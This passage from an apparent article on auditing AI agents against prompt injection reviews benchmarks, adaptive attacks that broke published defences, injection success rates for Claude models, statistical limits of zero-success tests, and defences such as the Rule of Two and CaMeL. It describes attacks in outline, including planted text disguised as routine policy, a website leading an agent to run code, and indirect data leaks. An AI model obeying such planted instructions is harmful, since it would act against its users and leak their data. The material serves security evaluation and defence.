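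After each run, a program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the attacker's goal was met. The researchers chose not to use a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too. They also recorded how often the agent completed the user's request, with and without an attack. A buyer needs the completion rates as well as the attack success rate, because an agent that refused every request would resist every attack but be useless.

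In 2024, fewer than 25% of the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against the best agents, and a separate detector cut the rate to 8%. Those models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's library of tests, the institute's American counterpart extended the benchmark for a joint exercise. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairs of requests and attacks in the benchmark.

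The result of such a test depends on where the planted text enters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical malicious text, either in the result of a tool call or in the tool's description. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text 8.8% of the time in results and 74.6% of the time in descriptions, while GPT-4.1's rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, which model was safer depended on where the text was placed. Testing only tool results understated the typical model's higher rate by just 1.4 percentage points, but a buyer can't tell in advance whether her model is typical.

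Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating their attacks as a fixed test. They pointed out that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, and wanted others to add attacks designed against each new defence. But many developers tested their defences only against existing attacks.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapted

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, each with a method chosen to suit it. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. In the main automated method against injection, a language model proposed attack texts, a program scored how well each worked against the defended system, and the model then varied the best ones. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

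| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark off trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model to resist planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Have a separate model screen the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Have a separate model screen the text | 71% |
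| MELON | Run the agent again with a different request and look for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. An auditor who saw only these figures would have had good reason to be impressed by the defenses.

Many of the successful texts did not look hostile. One presented deleting a file as the way company policy required staff to log a calendar change. It read like routine office business, as did the email that got past Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of real mail. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

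The researchers gave their attackers a lot of help, including ample computing power and, against the screening models, the detector's confidence score after each try. A fraudster who sends one email to a stranger's assistant has neither, so these rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But their results show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks was very weak evidence that a defence was hard to break.

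A real attacker can also practise before attacking. OWASP notes that limits on access and volume help less when the attacker can use the same or a similar model elsewhere. Anyone can buy the mail assistant, so an attacker could open an account, test a thousand emails on it, and then send the one that works to somebody else's mailbox.

### Injection rates in 2026

Models have become much harder to hijack since those experiments. Much of the public evidence comes from system cards, the safety and performance reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. The figures below for Opus 4.5 come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for the two later models from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

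| Claude model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Coding agent | 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten, 63.0% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding agent | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a graphical interface | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8 | General injection test by the security firm Gray Swan | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
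| Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios |

Only the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 allow a direct comparison between models, and they show a clear improvement. The results for Opus 4.6 depend heavily on the kind of agent, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the zero from the coding test while selling an agent that clicks through web pages.

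An attack success rate of zero can also be correct for the attacks tested but misleading about others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested Auto Mode on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, who had earlier planted false memories in ChatGPT, then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts. He set up a website that led the agent to run his code through its own reasonable-looking steps, without any instruction to do something harmful.

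### What a thousand failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts against the mail assistant and all of them fail. The true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^1000, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. If *p* were any higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes, so 0.3% is called the 95% upper bound.

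Even at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. This follows from how the bound is defined, as the rate at which 1,000 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. A longer test doesn't lower the attacker's chance if the attacker makes as many attempts as the test did. After 2,000 failures the bound falls to 0.15%, and an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts at that rate again has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

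| Failed attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that 1,000 attempts succeed at least once at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

The software company's fifty blocked emails are therefore consistent with an attack success rate of up to almost 6%. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from a rate that a patient attacker could exploit.

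The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same, independent chance of success, which isn't true of real attempts. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others, so repeating a scenario adds less information than trying a new one. The upper bound on the attack success rate in the Auto Mode test is about 0.4% if the test counts as 720 independent runs, but about 4% if it counts as 72 scenarios.

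Rehberger's success rate was far above both figures, and bad luck in sampling can't explain the difference. An upper bound applies only to further draws from the pool the testers sampled, and Rehberger designed an attack outside that pool. No number of further runs of the same 72 scenarios would have revealed the weakness.

Testers also cannot cover every possible attack. In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate that there are around 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens. They sort effective attacks into six mechanisms, such as faking the source of an instruction or giving the model a reason to comply, and find that common benchmarks cover only part of this range. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest in attacking an email assistant, participants favoured the mechanisms that benchmarks test least. Only about 2% of the distinct entries in that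 contest and another one worked, but an attacker can discard the failures.

Testers can get closer to a real attacker by adapting their attacks as they go. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defences. The testers could then report, for example, that four people who understood the mail filter spent ten days on it and failed to get a message out. That would give a buyer some idea of how much work an attack would take, which a percentage alone doesn't show. Existing schemes set no maximum success rate for attacks, and a maximum would mean little unless the scheme also specified who attacks, for how long and with what knowledge. Even then, according to Nasr and colleagues, the best result a defence can achieve is that the evaluation will "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

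### When the agent changes after the test

A test result applies to the version the testers attacked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May. Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models on 9 November. A company that tested its assistant in June and installed each upgrade could have replaced the model several times before the next yearly audit.

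A newer model isn't harder to hijack in every setting. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. A company running a coding agent on the better of those two would have lost some resistance by upgrading. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards block injections less effectively, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic and Simula can both be right about the numbers, since whether Mythos 5 is more resistant depends on which test a buyer cares about.

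Adding a tool, such as the calendar in the earlier example, can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. The old results don't cover the tool's output or its description, both of which the model reads.

Fixed tests are useful for checking whether an upgrade has made an agent more vulnerable. Because the attacks stay the same, the company can run them on the old and new versions overnight and compare the success rates. A rise from 0 to 12 successes in 1,000 attempts is a good reason to postpone the upgrade. An auditor could check that the company runs this comparison before every change of model, prompt or tool, and that somebody has the authority to stop a release. Zero successes on both versions would still not show that the new one can withstand attacks adapted to it.

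### Defences outside the model

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by examining what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it. In Jing's test, described earlier, a policy gate outside the model gave the same decision every time for the same action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take.

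Narisetty and colleagues tested whether such a defence withstands an adaptive attack. They chose Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes those rules and can loosen them during a task, so the researchers attacked that model. Their planted text described the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step. They ran the experiment three times with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on eight user requests in each of AgentDojo's office, bank and Slack settings.

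The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did no better against Progent, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging compared with the results of Nasr and colleagues, but the adaptive attack was much weaker than theirs. It used one handwritten template instead of thousands of automated refinements, and the template's polite wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. The researchers who ran this test also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, though they state the limits of their result plainly.

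The protection reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

In the office setting, the attack success rate was zero both with and without Progent. The small model read the planted text in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question. A company that had tested only the protected version would have credited Progent with stopping every attack, so an auditor should also ask for the result with the defence switched off.

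### Auditing against the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets out the design rule that OWASP recommends. Without supervision by a person or another reliable check, an agent may combine at most two of these in a session: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or data, and external action. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

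Meta's own example is an email assistant, which can give up any one of the properties.

| What the assistant gives up | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | It ignores new customers, and a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment with no real mail | It is useless for managing an inbox |
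| Free communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft | It cannot answer strangers overnight |

For the software company, restricting communication is the only realistic choice. An auditor could verify the restriction the same way as the limit on recipients, by having the assistant's program attempt what the rule forbids. She would list every way data can leave a session, including links and images in the answer window, and try each one. She would also have the program try to send a message to an unknown address without approval.

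An agent's memory needs a separate check. Meta lets an agent start over in a new session with an empty context, but if the agent then loads its saved notes, they may bring in a stranger's text. A session that looks free of untrustworthy input may therefore contain some. The auditor would need to see where each note came from, or treat every session that loads notes as exposed to untrustworthy input.

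The rule allows an agent's capabilities to change within a session. For example, an agent might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens private files. An auditor can test whether that loss is permanent.

Meta acknowledges that the rule is a bad fit for some attractive products, such as a background agent for which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It also lists problems that the rule doesn't prevent, including the agent's mistakes, misinformation in its answers, and users clicking through warnings without reading them. A planted email could still make the assistant summarise a supplier's offer wrongly, and the user might sign the contract.

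### Auditing CaMeL

The Rule of Two treats a whole session as exposed once the agent has read a stranger's email. CaMeL, the data-labelling method from 2025 that OWASP also recommends, tracks each piece of data separately. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and extracts the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks a policy before every tool call.

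Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Anna the minutes from a supplier's email. The program finds the email, extracts the minutes, looks up Anna in the address book and sends them. An instruction planted in the email to send a copy to another address can't add a step, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email. If the user instead asks the assistant to send the minutes to the address in the supplier's signature, the label shows that the address came from a stranger. The policy can then block the message or have the assistant check with the user.

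According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the kinds of injection it was designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. It lost less usefulness than Progent did in Narisetty and colleagues' own experiment, but CaMeL ran on a much stronger model. A company has to rebuild its agent to use CaMeL but can add Progent to an existing one.

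An auditor would confirm that every tool call passes through the policy check by reading the code and attempting a call that bypasses it. She would also read the policies, since one that lets any data go anywhere would make the labels pointless. And she would test the labels by forwarding, saving and copying a stranger's email and checking whether its text is still labeled with the right source. Narisetty and colleagues consider the labeling neglected in every system they surveyed. For example, if a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system treats it as the user's own words.

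Some requests require the agent to act on what an outsider wrote, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one. CaMeL handles these by asking the user to approve the action, and users may tire of approving them. It is not designed to stop harm done purely through text, so a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary.

Data can also leak indirectly, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. In a simple case, the program requests an outside web page only if a private message contains a certain word. The page's owner can learn from the request that the word is there, even though no confidential text leaves the mailbox.

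CaMeL has not yet faced the kind of sustained, independent attack that broke the 12 earlier defences, so Narisetty and colleagues regard confidence in such systems as premature. Testers should still attack an agent built this way. They can start from a list of its tools, policies and outside connections, and look for an action that escapes the check or for mislabelled data. If they find either, the company can usually fix the flaw in ordinary code, and the auditor can repeat the attempt to confirm that it now fails.
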